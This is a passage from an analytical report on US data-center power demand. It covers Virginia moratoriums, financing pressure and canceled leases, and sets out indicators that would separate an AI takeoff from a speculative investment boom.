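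In October, Amazon dropped plans for data centers on a former university campus in the county after residents and officials fought the project (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). Nearby Spotsylvania County has called for a statewide moratorium (Kiser, 2026, *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority to Pause High-Demand Projects*).

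These decisions can reduce power contracts in Virginia without changing how much computing anyone wants. The pause on substations may matter most, because it could delay power for data centers that already have approval.

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed moratoriums as nearly irrelevant because they covered places with few or no data centers. Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW of planned data centers. Loudoun's pause is much harder to dismiss, but it should have little effect on sites due in 2026 because they normally got their approvals long ago.

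Knuhtsen and colleagues also note that developers often move a blocked project somewhere it is easier to build, so a fall in Loudoun's numbers may not mean total demand has fallen.

### Financing and canceled leases

A developer can lose its construction funding even when it has a willing tenant. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 made this more likely, because a company with a lower share price raises less by selling new shares, and nervous lenders charge more interest. If a developer borrows $24 billion of the $30 billion cost of a 1 GW data center, each extra percentage point of interest costs it $240 million a year. That is more than twice what the rise in PJM's capacity price since 2024/25 would add to the data center's annual costs.

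Hyperscalers can pay for much of their construction with income from their other businesses, so tighter credit should hurt smaller developers first. If a hyperscaler then takes over a failed developer's site, the contracted power stays the same.

Contracts can also outlast demand. A customer bound by AEP Ohio's minimum charges could remain in the utility's total long after the customer stops buying chips.

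Canceled leases are ambiguous for a similar reason. The tenant may have needed less computing, or it may have found a site that would be ready sooner. The landlord usually keeps the grid connection and looks for another tenant, as happened when Microsoft took the Abilene expansion that OpenAI had dropped. If another AI company quickly rents the space at a similar price, the cancellation is weak evidence about total demand. Empty space and falling rents across many sites would be much stronger evidence of a slump.

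### Takeoff or speculative boom

In an AI takeoff, AI systems would speed up the research that produces better AI systems, so their capabilities would rise rapidly. Computing would become much more valuable to the companies involved, but power contracts and grid connection queues might be slow to reflect this.

If a takeoff began, a company's fastest response would be to move chips it already has from serving customers to research, which might not change its power use. It could then rent chips from competitors, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, and pay extra for on-site power. New grid connections would come last, because on Dominion's schedule, a request filed the day the takeoff began would lead to power more than three years later.

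Grid planners do not seem to expect a takeoff. PJM's *Charles River Associates review of data center forecast methodology* (2026) starts with the power that data centers nationwide would use if supply were unlimited. This demand grows 17% a year before 2032 and only 3% a year afterward. Demand from AI training grows 10% a year before 2032.

In a speculative boom, companies buy power mainly because their rivals are buying it and they fear being left without any. Queues, contracts and capacity prices would rise in both cases, but other evidence should differ:

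| Evidence | Approaching takeoff | Speculative boom |
|---|---|---|
| Finished data centers | Fill quickly and stay busy | Fill slowly or stay partly empty |
| Power purchases | High premiums for power within months | Many cheap claims on power years away |
| Rent for existing chips | Rises, even for older models | Falls as new sites open |
| Source of money | Mostly revenue from AI | Mostly loans and new shares |

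None of these signs is conclusive. Developers may pay a premium for on-site power only because grid connections are slow. Data centers could be full because ordinary AI products are popular. Companies would copy their rivals in a takeoff too, since falling behind could harm them even more.

Revenue can be a misleading test of an AI boom. A company that used its chips to improve its own AI would earn nothing from them at first, so the early stages of a takeoff could look like a bubble in its accounts. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimated in 2025 that US companies were spending $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which would have to earn at least that much over its lifetime. OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined revenue of $20 billion that year, though it had been tripling annually. Spending has since grown, and The Standard reports that Alphabet, Amazon,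 Meta and Microsoft are expected to spend over $650 billion in 2026.

The length of the boom is also weak evidence of whether it is speculative. In *The AI Power Surge*, Smith modeled a scenario in which AI investment followed the pattern of the dot-com boom, so the surge that began in late 2023 would soon end. Spending has outlasted that scenario, but speculation can continue for years.

Comparing contracts with actual power use would be more informative. Dominion's data centers drew 4 GW of their contracted 9.8 GW at the 2025 peak, or about 40%. If their contracts grew to 15 GW and the draw rose to 9 GW, the share would be 60%, and customers would clearly be using the new capacity. If the draw reached only 4.5 GW, the share would be 30%, which could reflect a speculative boom or just a large number of new sites. A high share would be evidence against a purely speculative boom, but it could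 not distinguish a takeoff from ordinary growth in AI use.
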